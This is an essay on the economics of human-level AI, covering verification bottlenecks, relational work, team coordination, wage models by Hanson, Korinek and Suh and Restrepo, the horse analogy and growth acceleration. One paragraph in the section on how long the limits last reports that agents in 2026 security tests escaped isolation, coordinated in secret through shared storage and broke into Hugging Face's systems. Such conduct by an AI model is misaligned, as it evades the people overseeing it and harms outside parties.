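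Human-level AI could by definition check work as well as a person could, and software can already check a formal proof line by line. Catalini and colleagues warn that a machine judge may share the blind spots of the machine it is judging. That warning applies to current systems, and the Center for AI Safety's automated judge, which passed nearly three times as much work as human evaluators did, supports it. With human-level AI, accountability would remain a reason to involve people, because a client may want someone to sue. Insurance and warranties can meet part of that need without anyone inspecting every item, and Catalini and colleagues expect firms to sell cover for AI's mistakes.

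Firms can also skip the checking, which is a more awkward problem for workers. A bottleneck raises pay only if production has to pass through it. Catalini and colleagues argue that a firm can profit from unverified work while others bear much of the risk. In that case, output looks healthy while errors accumulate, and the checkers never get the high wages that their scarcity would suggest.

The supply of people who can check AI's work may also shrink. Experts learn by doing routine work, and if AI does it instead, fewer beginners will become experts. Existing experts also weaken their own advantage when they record what they know in data used to train the AI that replaces them. A shortage of experts would raise the pay of established experts for a while, at the expense of people starting out.

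### Services that people want from people

The three limits so far concern what machines can do. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told Patel about a limit that would remain even if machines were perfect. In what Imas calls the relational sector, buyers value a product partly because a person was involved in it.

Imas's category of relational work could include medicine as well as ballet. A doctor fills in insurance forms, calls pharmacies and talks to patients. If AI did everything except deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient, and patients paid more to have a person do that part, the doctor's job would be relational. In an experiment Imas described, people bid real money for an art print. They valued a unique print much more highly if a person had made it than if AI had. When they learned that there were 500 copies, they valued the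 human-made print much less, while they valued the AI-made print the same as before.

People differ from horses in this respect, because buyers of transport did not care what pulled the cart. But art is about the most favourable example for this argument, since authorship is a large part of what a collector pays for, and it is weak evidence about accountants. Imas admits that nobody has the data needed to say how many jobs are relational. Collecting it would mean asking customers what they would pay for each service with and without a person providing it.

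Trammell replied by imagining a Mongolian economist, centuries ago, trying to predict life after automation. The economist might have reasoned that people would soon have all the yurts, yogurt and horse-like transport they wanted, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. Trammell thinks the same will probably happen again. Consistent with this, renting an Nvidia H100, a chip for running AI, costs more than it did three years ago, despite better chips and far more of them, because people keep finding new uses for computing.

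Other historical evidence supports Imas. As machines made goods cheaper over the last two centuries, people spent more on services, and most of those services needed workers. Neither record is conclusive, because buyers seldom had a choice between a human service and an equally good machine.

Relational work could support good wages even if it received only a small share of spending, as long as the economy grew enough. But people would have to strongly prefer human workers across a wide range of services.

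### Uneven skills, and why pay may fall first

Even if no one preferred work done by people, people might stay competitive with AI for a while by working in teams. This is the theme of *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute by Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), and of the technical paper behind it, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026). Legg co-founded DeepMind.

Most tests compare one AI system with one person, but firms are made up of people with different strengths. In the essay's experiment, as 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026) describes it, 100 people took tests in mathematics, verbal reasoning, science, pattern recognition, culture and economics. A person's score in one subject barely predicted their score in another, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. The weak link between subjects is surprising, since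 psychologists have found for a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and 100 people is a small sample. The gain from pairing matters more for the argument, because copies of one AI model all have the same weaknesses.

The paper separates two abilities. Competence is how well an agent does its tasks, and coordination is how well it works with others. Competence raises output per worker at any size of firm, while coordination determines how large a firm can usefully grow. In the paper's example, output per worker peaks when the number of workers is

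1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is their average coordination. At 0.75, the level of an ordinary worker, the best size is six. At 0.9 it is about 16, and at 0.99 it is 174. Once c passes 1, a bigger firm always produces more per worker, and one giant AI firm can take over any market large enough.

The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. Coordinators score 1 at both but help everyone else work together. Team competence combines the two skills with an elasticity of 0.5, so the weaker skill holds a team back. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8, while a team of one coder and one writer averages 5 on both skills and has a competence of 5. In firms of seven, the specialists earn 4.15 each and the coordinators earn 2.41.

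Now AI arrives that is only as good as the average person working alone, with a competence of 1.69. Human teams are still far better than AI teams, and all 14 people keep their jobs and produce as much as before. But specialists' pay drops to 2.90 and coordinators' to 1.30, because their output sells for less. Before AI, buyers wanted more than the 14 people could supply, which kept the price at 0.30. Anyone can run more copies of the AI at a cost of 1 each, so the price falls to about 0.20, the cost of making the same thing with AI.

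Nobody quits because each person's fallback, the value of not working in these firms, is only 0.25, well below their pay. If AI then surpasses every person at coding and writing but remains poor at coordination, specialists earn 0.39 and coordinators, who score lowest on any individual test, earn 0.48. Imas concludes that AI's impact will probably appear in wages before employment.

That order depends on the low fallback. When the fallback is 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy, the order can reverse. In one case, as AI's skills improve from 3 to about 3.3, the number of specialists in a mixed firm falls from 4.58 to zero while their pay stays the same. In another, all twelve specialists have work until AI's coordination reaches about 0.85, and then none do. Unemployment benefits and minimum wages raise the fallback in real economies, and employers are often reluctant to cut pay, so jobs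 could well disappear before pay falls. Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts.

Experiments with real teams partly support the model. ScienceBlog's *Some people reliably make any team they join perform better than expected* reports a Harvard finding that some people consistently improve the groups they join, and that skill at reading emotions, not IQ, distinguishes them. These people correspond to the model's coordinators. The advantage of human teams with mixed expertise looks less secure. One Useful Thing's *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a trial with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, in which one person with AI did as well as a commercial expert and a technical expert working together without it. The trial used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now very old models.

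### How long the limits last

Each of these arguments depends on its limit holding while everything around it gets cheaper. But the more a bottleneck pays, the more a firm gains by removing it. The robot arms that stood bottles upright cost more than a hundred times as much as a person. If AI did for free the tasks that now account for 90% of spending, pay for the rest would rise a hundredfold, and the robot would be nearly competitive without any further progress. The relational sector is the only exception, because its buyers are paying for the person.

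Robotics is still a bottleneck in late 2026, since standing bottles upright on a table is much easier than rewiring a house. But the bottleneck can ease suddenly, as it did when better control software alone made robot arms reliable and far cheaper to run.

The evidence on coordination is more mixed. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that a team's output grows with the number of AI agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so that 100 agents produce about 9 to 23 times as much as one. The giant firm would need a power above 1. These estimates ignore the value of finishing sooner, which is a main reason to use many agents. *Which AI Collaborates Best with Humans?* (2026), a press release from the company Skillprint, reports that human teams won 84% of their rounds of a cooperative video game and AI teams 14%, and that the AI teams got worse as they grew from two agents to four. The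 comparison included only 25 human games, and the game, in which players jump between platforms while roped together, is not much like office work.

Better rules may help AI agents coordinate. Researchers at Harvard built a marketplace in which agents bid for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money depending on the results. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* reports that the agents learned to coordinate and gradually took on specialised roles, on problems ranging from mathematics to hardware design.

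The most striking example is one that Imas and colleagues count as a failure. During security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared storage area, turned it into a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages. Some 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to, and they held false beliefs about how the test would grade them. Still, the incident offers little reassurance to people whose wages depend on AI agents being unable to organise themselves in large numbers.

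## Wages when machines can do every task

If machines overcome all of these limits, people are no longer needed for any task, and workers lose the high pay that comes from being indispensable. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson found very little earlier research on what would then happen to wages, and built a growth model to study the question.

### Machines that help, then compete

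In Hanson's model, ordinary computers help people work, while intelligent machines can take a person's place. At first, intelligent machines cost too much to build. As ordinary computers get cheaper, output grows and wages rise in line with output per person. But once renting an intelligent machine costs no more than hiring a person, employers have no reason to pay anyone more than the rent. From then on, wages fall as fast as the price of computers.

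Suppose the price of a machine that can replace a worker halves every two years, as Hanson assumes, and investors want a 5% return. The machine's yearly rent has to cover interest and its loss of value, which together come to about 40% of its price. A worker can therefore keep earning $50,000 a year until the machine's price falls to about $126,000. Two years later the wage is $25,000, and after ten years it is about $1,600. Hanson notes that wages might well fall below what a person needs to survive.

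In a more gradual version of the model, computers first take the jobs where people have the smallest advantage. The wage then depends on output per person multiplied by the share of job types that people still hold. In one of Hanson's examples, computers' share of job types rises from 25% to 75% in four years, while output per person grows by 22% a year. Output per person more than doubles, but people hold only a third as many job types, so the wage falls by about 26%.

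Wages can still rise in two cases. If the owners of capital want services that only people can provide, wages rise with the economy again. Wages can also keep rising if the jobs that remain are ones where people's advantage over computers grows without limit.

### A collapse before the last task

Hanson's example suggests that wages can fall well before machines do everything. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows when this happens. Its model ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and machines steadily become able to do tasks that need more.

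Suppose there are ten machines for every worker, a machine does an automated task exactly as well as a person, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If a worker without machines produces 1, Korinek and Suh's formulas give these results:

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
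| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| All | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Early on, machines are plentiful in the tasks they can do, and people concentrate on the rest, where workers are scarce. As machines become able to do more tasks, the same ten machines are spread more thinly and displaced workers crowd into the tasks that remain. Once machines can do 91% of tasks, people are no scarcer than machines, and the wage equals the income from one machine. By then the wage has fallen nearly four-fifths from its peak, even though 9% of tasks still need a person. In Korinek and Suh's illustration, which uses an elasticity of 0.2, the fall is more abrupt. Pay rises until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards it drops by about 85%.

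In the bottleneck calculation, people who did the last 10% of tasks earned a hundred times their old pay, but that calculation assumed unlimited free work from machines. Here, with 90% of tasks automated, workers earn 1.2 times their old pay when there are ten machines per worker and about 30 times when there are a hundred, approaching 100 times only as the number of machines grows without limit. Pay therefore depends on how fast tasks are automated compared with how fast machines are built. Once machines can do every task, a worker earns what one machine earns, however many machines there are.

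Korinek and Suh simulate the race between automation and capital accumulation from a starting point where machines do 61% of tasks, each worker has 4.6 machines and the labour share is 66%. If 1% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, so that some always remain, wages and output both grow by about 2% a year indefinitely. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated. If it takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, when there are enough machines to make labour scarce again.

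After a collapse, the wage is about 64% below its starting level. The simulations hold general technology fixed, but better technology could raise wages again. If it increased the output of the same people and machines by 2% a year, wages would take about 52 years to recover, or about 11 years at 10% a year.

How fast automation can proceed while wages keep rising depends on how fast people save and invest. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, savers expand the stock of machines by up to 18% a year in the long run. Wages then keep rising as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18% a year, and they rise fastest when it shrinks by 9% a year. If savers expanded the stock by only 5% a year, the limit would be 5%.

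### Why compute and labour add up

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist who developed the task model with Acemoglu, looks at where such an economy ends up. He starts from two premises.

The first premise is that AI reaches human level, meaning it can do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute, however large. This includes physical work, where computers control machinery, and work that depends on human contact. Restrepo accepts that an AI therapist may lack a human touch, but argues that enough compute could make up for it. He suspects few people would insist on a human therapist if they could have a system with the skills of the world's best, available at any hour. The second premise is that the amount of compute keeps growing without limit.

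In a hypothetical care home, each unit of care takes one hour of nursing and one hour of record-keeping. The home has 100 workers, who can do either job. AI needs one unit of compute to do an hour of record-keeping but four to do an hour of nursing, because lifting and washing people is harder for a machine. A unit of care provided entirely by AI therefore uses five units of compute.

With no compute, the workers split evenly between the two jobs and produce 50 units of care an hour, or half a unit each. As compute becomes plentiful, AI takes over the records and everyone moves to nursing. Once there is more compute than the records need, the rest goes into nursing too. An extra nurse then saves four units of compute, enough to produce 0.8 units of care, and the wage equals that gain to the home.

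| Compute | Units of care an hour | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 200 | 120 | 0.8 | 67% |
| 2,000 | 480 | 0.8 | 17% |
| 20,000 | 4,080 | 0.8 | 2% |

In the last three rows, the home's output is (compute + 4 × workers) / 5, so compute can substitute for workers at a fixed rate. Before machines could nurse, care needed both nurses and compute for the records, so extra compute made nurses more valuable. Now extra compute adds care without changing nurses' pay.

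Restrepo proves that the same happens with any number of tasks, provided that doubling all inputs doubles output. If every task is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + the compute needed to replace all workers)

where Q is the economy's compute and A is the output from one unit of it. Each worker earns A multiplied by the compute needed to replace them at the hardest task they can do. This is the compute-equivalent wage.

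For output to keep growing, compute has to go into every bottleneck task, including those where people have a comparative advantage. If AI specialised in records and left the nursing to people, as the theory of trade might seem to suggest, the home would have more and more record-keeping capacity for the same 100 nurses, and output would stop growing.

People can keep doing supplementary work permanently. Restrepo's possible examples include crafts, hospitality and the work of judges. This doesn't lead to rising wages, because if a potter's pay exceeded the cost of replacing them with compute, somebody would replace them.

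Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but once machines can do every task, it would barely be affected. Catalini and colleagues reply that human work would still matter, because AI work that nobody checks would do hidden damage and reduce the economy's capital. But checking is also work, and Restrepo's first premise is that enough compute can do any work. They are therefore disputing that premise, and their objection is strongest while AI still makes mistakes that it cannot catch.

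### How soon the labour share could fall

Wages stay fixed while output grows with compute, so the labour share tends to zero. In Restrepo's model, it can be no larger than

compute needed to replace all workers / (total compute + compute needed to replace all workers)

Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and the world's computers at about 10^21. The second figure rests on a 2023 estimate by AI Impacts. Ten billion brains, a round number for the world's population, would perform 10^26 to 10^28 operations per second. Compute would have to grow between 100,000 and 10 million times to match them, which takes 17 to 23 doublings. If it doubles every year, the maximum labour share develops like this:

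| Years of doubling | If a brain does 10^16 | If a brain does 10^18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 20 | 9% | 90% |
| 30 | 0.01% | 0.9% |

Whichever brain estimate is right, the maximum labour share falls from 90% to 10% in just over six doublings. Years of little change in the labour share would therefore be weak evidence that it would stay stable.

The dates are much less certain than the overall pattern of wages. They rely on estimates of the brain's computing power, but AI could need far more or far less compute than that to do people's work. Better software would bring the fall in wages forward, because AI would need fewer operations to match a worker. Slower growth in compute would delay it. At one doubling every three years, 17 to 23 doublings would take about 50 to 70 years.

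In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question whether compute can keep growing exponentially. Yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Graphics chips, which run most AI, have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Without gains in efficiency, spending would have to rise in proportion to compute.

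Thompson and colleagues also point out that the first premise is stronger than necessary. It is hard to imagine compute replacing athletes, since spectators pay to see humans struggle. But output can still grow without limit if AI does enough of the other work, so exceptions like this would not change the broad result.

### A gradual transition or an abrupt one

The care home also shows how wages might reach their final level. Suppose the software for both jobs already exists, but the home starts with no compute and acquires it slowly. At first AI helps with the records and the wage stays at 0.5. Once AI does all the records, the wage rises to 0.8 and stays there. Restrepo calls this a compute-binding transition. With more tasks and workers, the path is smoother and total wages rise throughout, although people's pay falls for a while when AI takes over one of their tasks.

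Now suppose compute is already plentiful but nobody has written software that can nurse. The 100 nurses limit output to 100 units, the records cost almost nothing, and the wage is 1. When somebody writes that software, 2,000 units of compute raise output to 480, and the wage drops to 0.8 at once. Restrepo calls this an algorithm-binding transition. Workers whose skills have not yet been automated earn a large premium because essential work can't be done without them, and they lose the whole premium when the software arrives.

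Evidence from late 2026 suggests a mixture of the abrupt and gradual cases. Freelance computer work resembles the abrupt case because the main obstacle to automating it is quality, while the robot arm resembles the gradual case because its main obstacle is cost. Thompson and colleagues also expect a mixture. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, which estimates that people will remain cheaper for decades even if automation costs halve every year.

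### Whether anything keeps wages up

The principle of comparative advantage, which people often cite in answer to fears about AI, doesn't determine what workers earn. According to this principle, even if AI is better at everything, people will still have work in the jobs where AI's advantage is smallest. In the care home, that job is nursing, all 100 workers do it, and none is unemployed. But as Matthew Barnett points out in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, comparative advantage is compatible with a wage too low to buy enough food.

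Restrepo gives a stronger reason for optimism by proving that total wages cannot fall below their level before AI. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI, where they could produce as much as they did before. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output. In a competitive economy, rearranging workers cannot raise output, so these workers must already earn at least as much as before.

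In the care home, ten workers who withdrew to such a zone would produce five units of care an hour, or 0.5 each, compared with the eight they earn together outside it. Better software cannot push the wage below 0.5 units an hour. Each unit of care takes two hours of work, and people can always do the hour that is more expensive to automate, which accounts for at least half of the cost.

The proof has three limits. First, it applies only to total wages. Suppose 50 of the workers can only keep records and the other 50 can only nurse, and that everyone earned 0.5 before AI. Afterwards the record-keepers earn 0.2 and the nurses earn 0.8. Total pay is the same, but half of the workers have lost 60% of their pay.

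The second limit is that the proof compares the final economy with one that has no compute, not with today's. Thompson and colleagues write that it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. The nurses whose wage dropped from 1 to 0.8 lost a fifth of their pay, but this is consistent with the proof because they still earned more than the original 0.5. Korinek and Suh's 64% fall is also consistent with it. A zone set up to restore today's wages would also need today's machines, which cost much more to rent once machines can do everything.

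The third limit is the assumption that people and compute are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land or energy, workers in the zone would compete with AI firms for them. Restrepo acknowledges this but argues that AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land. He shows that even if it did not, the sum of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise, though this would help people who own land more than people who rent it.

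### Land, energy and subsistence

Hanson and Restrepo disagree about wages because they make different assumptions about whether returns diminish as more computers are built. Both tie the wage to the cost of a machine that can do the same work. In Restrepo's model, each extra unit of compute adds as much output as the last, so the machine's cost, measured in goods, stays constant, and so does the wage. Hanson assumes that returns diminish even when every input grows together, so each additional computer adds less output and the wage falls.

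In the pessimistic case that Barnett develops, AI workers could multiply faster than factories, roads and other equipment in the short run. In the bread town, ten times as many workers sharing the same ovens would cut the wage from 6 loaves to about 2.4, and a hundred times as many would cut it to less than 1. In the long run, investors can build more ovens but not more land, so wages still fall even if equipment grows as fast as the number of AI workers.

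Barnett argues that scarce farmland kept most people close to subsistence for thousands of years, because populations grew until each person could barely feed themselves. Wages could not stay below that level for long, since people starved and labour became scarcer. AI removes that floor, so wages could fall until they only covered the energy needed to run an AI worker, which could be far less than a person needs to live.

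Barnett guesses that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. These are personal judgements rather than model results, and the arguments for one estimate are stronger than those for the other.

The long-run argument is hard to dispute if technology eventually stops improving. Barnett notes that 1% yearly growth in productivity for 30,000 years would multiply it by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But this is little guide to the next century, and land's effect on wages could be slow. If land receives 10% of income and that share stays fixed, multiplying workers and equipment a thousandfold halves the wage. Doubling productivity would make up for that. The fall would be faster if land were hard to replace, because its share of income would then grow.

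Scarce resources can also discourage investment. Korinek and Suh added a fixed supply of minerals, with a 10% share of income, to their scenario in which wages rise forever. Wages then peaked after about ten years, and after 25 years people earned no more than machines. So even a fixed resource with a small share of income can greatly affect wages when workers depend on continued investment.

The 20-year figure depends more on the short-run shortage of equipment, and the critics have a better case on this point. In *What About The Horses?*, the writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) replies that adding many AI workers would make factories and equipment more profitable, so people would build more of them. In the bread town, the wage returns to 6 loaves once there are ten times as many ovens. Tabarrok concedes that this might take a long time. Barnett accepts that AI could speed up construction and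 research enough to raise wages for many years.

Tabarrok also argues that AI is not a perfect substitute for people. A perfect substitute would replace the same number of people in every job. If AI can do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists, people gain by specialising in economics. Even college graduates and workers without degrees are imperfect substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of just under 2.

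Wages might rise at first for this reason, but they still have a limit. In the care home, one unit of compute replaces a record-keeper and four replace a nurse, so AI is an imperfect substitute in Tabarrok's sense. Specialising in nursing raises the wage from 0.5 to 0.8, but no further. It would keep rising only if technology made the workers themselves more productive, or if buyers wanted a person to do the job.

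Tabarrok's worst case is an expensive AI that closely copies people but doesn't speed up research or make anyone much richer, which would make it a so-so technology on the scale of the whole economy.

### The horse analogy

Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, gave the best-known warning that machines could replace people as they had replaced horses. In a 1982 article quoted by Conversable Economist (2016), he argued that past experience was no longer a reliable guide, because earlier machines had replaced muscle and computers were taking over the work of the nervous system. In a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), reprinted on the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), he predicted that people's role in production would shrink just as that of horses did when tractors arrived.

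The unemployment he feared did not come in the following decades, but earlier predictions about horses had also failed before the last one proved right. When canals opened in England in the 18th century, one horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo on water as on a road, yet demand for horses held up because people shipped far more goods. Railways then destroyed the long-distance coach trade. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in 1830 to one by 1833. But every train brought passengers and freight that needed carrying to and from the station, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Railways increased demand for the work horses still did, as spinning machines had done for handloom weavers.

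American horses did even better for a time. The US Department of Agriculture's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) reports about 4.3 million horses and mules in the country in 1840 and 23 million horses alone by 1910. Motor vehicles reached the towns first. Between 1910 and 1920, the number of horses away from farms fell from 3.2 million to 1.7 million, while the number on farms hardly changed. The bulletin also reports a fall in the market value of horses, which it attributes to motor vehicles.

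The farms followed. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, gives these figures for horses and mules together:

| Year | Horses and mules, in millions |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 |
| 1915 | 26.5 |
| 1930 | 18.9 |
| 1940 | 13.9 |
| 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1960 | 3.1 |

The horse population fell by 88% in 45 years. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, pointed out that the usual productivity statistics would have missed the problem, because the harvest per horse would rise every year, however few horses remained. Output per telephone operator also rose as automatic switchboards replaced operators. Rising output per worker is therefore weak evidence that workers are becoming more valuable.

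The horses' story applies to people only if several conditions hold, one of which is that the machine can do all of the work. Even tractors took decades to reach that point. Early models could plough but could not work between rows of growing crops, and a general-purpose tractor that could do so arrived only in 1924. In 1940, most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. AI in late 2026 is in some ways like an early tractor, strong at some tasks and unreliable at others, and a person's work is far more varied than a horse's.

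Another is that the worker must earn less than it costs to keep them. Suppose a horse can plough two acres a day or haul 10 ton-miles of goods, where a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile, and a tractor can plough ten acres or haul 100 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. A day of ploughing by the horse frees the tractor for a fifth of a day, enough to haul 20 ton-miles. If haulage earns 5 cents a ton-mile, the horse's work is worth $1. If feed and stabling cost $1.20, the farmer is better off selling the horse, despite its comparative advantage. More tractors make haulage cheaper, which lowers the value of the horse's work further. Barnett applies this calculation to people.

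A third requirement is that no other work is available. In Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that people, unlike horses, would have other work. Horses had none because people who saved money on transport and food did not spend it on things that needed horses. He expects customers to spend much of what AI saves them on things that need people, as they did when goods became cheaper. Services now make up about two-thirds of American consumer spending, and workers receive a larger share of revenue in services than in goods industries. Demand for human labour would disappear only if every product lost all its human work, from design to cleaning the factory.

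Albrecht calculates that if AI took over 85% of the economy, and the remaining 15% of spending went on goods and services with a labour share of at least 30%, the labour share of the whole economy would be at least 4.5%. At that share, the economy would have to be about 13 times as large as it is today for total pay to match 60% of today's output. So even if his figures are right, paid work would not disappear, but wages could still fall a lot.

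The 15% is also an assumption. According to Albrecht, Trammell argues that new products will erode it, just as original Coca-Cola's share of the soft drink market fell from 50% to below 20% when new drinks appeared. Albrecht replies that AI would have to draw spending away from every kind of human service at once. Who is right depends largely on the size of the relational sector.

Horses found such a niche. After reaching a low in the 1950s, their numbers rose again as people kept them for riding and company. An industry survey that Kilby cites counted 9.2 million in 2003, about a third of the 1915 peak.

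Finally, unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace them. In Hanson's model, income per person can rise quickly while wages collapse, as long as people keep a constant share of the capital. Leontief also thought people's future could differ from that of horses, because people "can reason, and in our democratic society they can vote". They can therefore change the rules on working hours and on who receives the income from machines. He recommended a shorter working week and public support for family incomes.

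## How far human-level AI could speed up economic growth

The amount of income from machines depends on how fast output grows. Trammell and Korinek point out that output per person in the United States has grown at a roughly constant rate for two centuries. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years. It would double in five years at 15% and in about two years at 40%.

Growth has been slow because machines need people to run them, so adding more machines, like ovens in the bread town, without adding workers raises output by less and less. Lasting growth has come from inventions that let each worker produce more, and people had to come up with them. Human-level AI could lift both limits because it could run the machines and do the research.

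Restrepo calculates how much each change would add in an economy where AI can do every task. In the long run, output grows at a yearly rate of

compute growth × (1 + 1/b)

where b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that implies a b of about 3. At that value, once technology is 1% more advanced, it takes 3% more research to keep it improving at the same rate. If compute grows by 30% a year, output grows by 40%. An economy that put all its compute into production would grow by 30% a year, and one that put it all into research would grow by 10%.

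### Machines that replace workers

If machines can do all the work, output is proportional to the stock of machines:

Y = A × K

A is the yearly output from a dollar's worth of machines. If people invest a share s of output in new machines, machines and output both grow each year by s × A minus the share of machines that wears out. The table assumes that s is 25% and that 5% of machines wear out each year.

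| Yearly output per dollar of machines | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| $0.29 | 2% |
| $0.50 | 7.5% |
| $1.00 | 20% |
| $2.00 | 45% |

The first row uses the ratio of output to capital that *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes for the United States today. At that ratio, the economy would grow no faster than it does now even if machines replaced every worker. For faster growth, machines also have to be cheap relative to what they produce. If AI systems that cost $50,000 each did $50,000 worth of work a year, the economy would be in the third row. But computers go out of date quickly, and if 20% of machines wore out each year, growth in that row would be only 5%.

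Trammell and Korinek show that machines can speed up growth without being perfect replacements for people, as long as the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour stays above 1. The economy then grows at s × A or at the rate at which technology makes workers more productive, whichever is higher. If technology also keeps raising A, the growth rate rises without limit, which economists call a growth explosion. With an elasticity below 1, the economy grows at the lower of the two rates.

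In Hanson's model, output grows by 4.3% a year while computers only help workers, and by 45% a year once computers are cheap enough to replace them. Computers get cheaper at the same pace in both periods, but at first this improves only the part of production that uses computers, and later it also improves the part that people used to do.

The main objection is that something other than labour may run short, such as the means of making the machines. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray in which robots can replace people in ordinary production but are worse than people at making robots. Growth continues if an hour of robot work in the robot factory yields more than an hour of new robot work, because robots can then multiply without human help. If it yields less, the factory depends on people and output reaches a ceiling.

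Land and minerals could also limit growth. If production cannot easily do without them, output stops growing no matter how many machines there are. If their share of income stays constant, growth can continue as long as technology keeps improving.

### Machines that do research

Economists often describe research with an equation like this one:

growth rate of technology = k × R / Z^b

R is research effort, Z is the level of technology and k is a constant. If b is 3, research effort has to grow by 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1% a year. This fits the past reasonably well, since the number of researchers has risen enormously while growth has stayed steady or slowed.

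A one-time jump in research effort therefore raises growth only temporarily. Suppose AI multiplies research effort by ten overnight, and effort then keeps growing by 3% a year as before. Technology at first improves by 10% a year, but this rate halves within four years and falls to about 2% after 20. Technology ends up 2.15 times as advanced as it would have been, a gain equal to 77 years of progress at the old rate, but growth returns to 1%. Growth stays higher only if research effort keeps growing faster than it used to, as it would if AI did the research and compute grew by 30% a year.

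A fixed amount of research could produce explosive growth only if b were negative, meaning that each discovery made the next one easier. If growing output also pays for more research machines, b only has to be below 1. An estimate of 3 is well above both limits.

AI may also multiply research effort by much less than ten. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the logic of bottlenecks to research. (He is not the Jones who modelled weak links with Tonetti.) He treats a research project as a set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and assumes that a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. He then calculates how much faster research could go if AI became infinitely good at some of the tasks:

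| Tasks that AI does infinitely well | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| Half of what machines and materials do now | 1.44 times |
| Everything machines and materials do now | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus 25% of researchers' tasks | 4 times |
| The same, plus 90% of researchers' tasks | 225 times |

To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about half of researchers' tasks, no matter how capable it was. If it took over 80% of them, machines would need to become only about ten times as productive to get the same speedup.

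The elasticity comes from an earlier study in which Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor compared the output of research teams across hundreds of fields. That study compared people, not machines, so it is indirect evidence about AI. But Jones also points out that a computer can run a regression in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, and economics has not advanced at anything like that speed.

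His limits mostly concern AI that leaves some research to people. Human-level AI would not need to, but equipment and materials would still cost money. If they took a sixth of research spending, the same formula would give a maximum speedup of 36 times. The limit would be lower in fields that depend on experiments, such as drug development and particle physics, than in mathematics and software, which consist almost entirely of thinking. The whole economy may then face what he calls a double bottleneck, because overall productivity depends most on the fields that improve slowest.

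Much smaller accelerations would still matter a great deal. Benjamin Jones notes that if productivity grew by 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times their starting level, rather than about 15 times.

### When machines do both

If machines both produce goods and do research, growth can feed on itself. More machines raise output and also improve technology, which raises output again, and part of the extra output pays for more machines. In one of the models that Trammell and Korinek review, the long-run relationship, with a fixed number of people, is

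output growth = (a + c/b) × growth in machines

Here a is the share of production that machines do and c is the share of research that they do. If the bracket is greater than 1, output grows faster than the stock of machines. Investors who spend a constant share of output on machines then add them faster and faster, and growth accelerates. If the bracket equals 1, growth is steady, and if it is less than 1, growth fades. With a b of 3, a 10% rise in the number of machines eventually raises output by these amounts:

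| Share of production that machines do | If machines do all research | If machines do half of research |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.3% | 5.7% |
| 67% | 10.0% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 12.3% | 10.7% |

The first row is close to capital's share of income today, so automating all research would not be enough to make growth accelerate. In the last row, growth speeds up so much that the equations predict infinite output by a particular date. No real economy would get that far, because something would run out first. But land and other fixed resources would prevent the acceleration altogether only if they received a large share of income, at least a third if machines did everything else.

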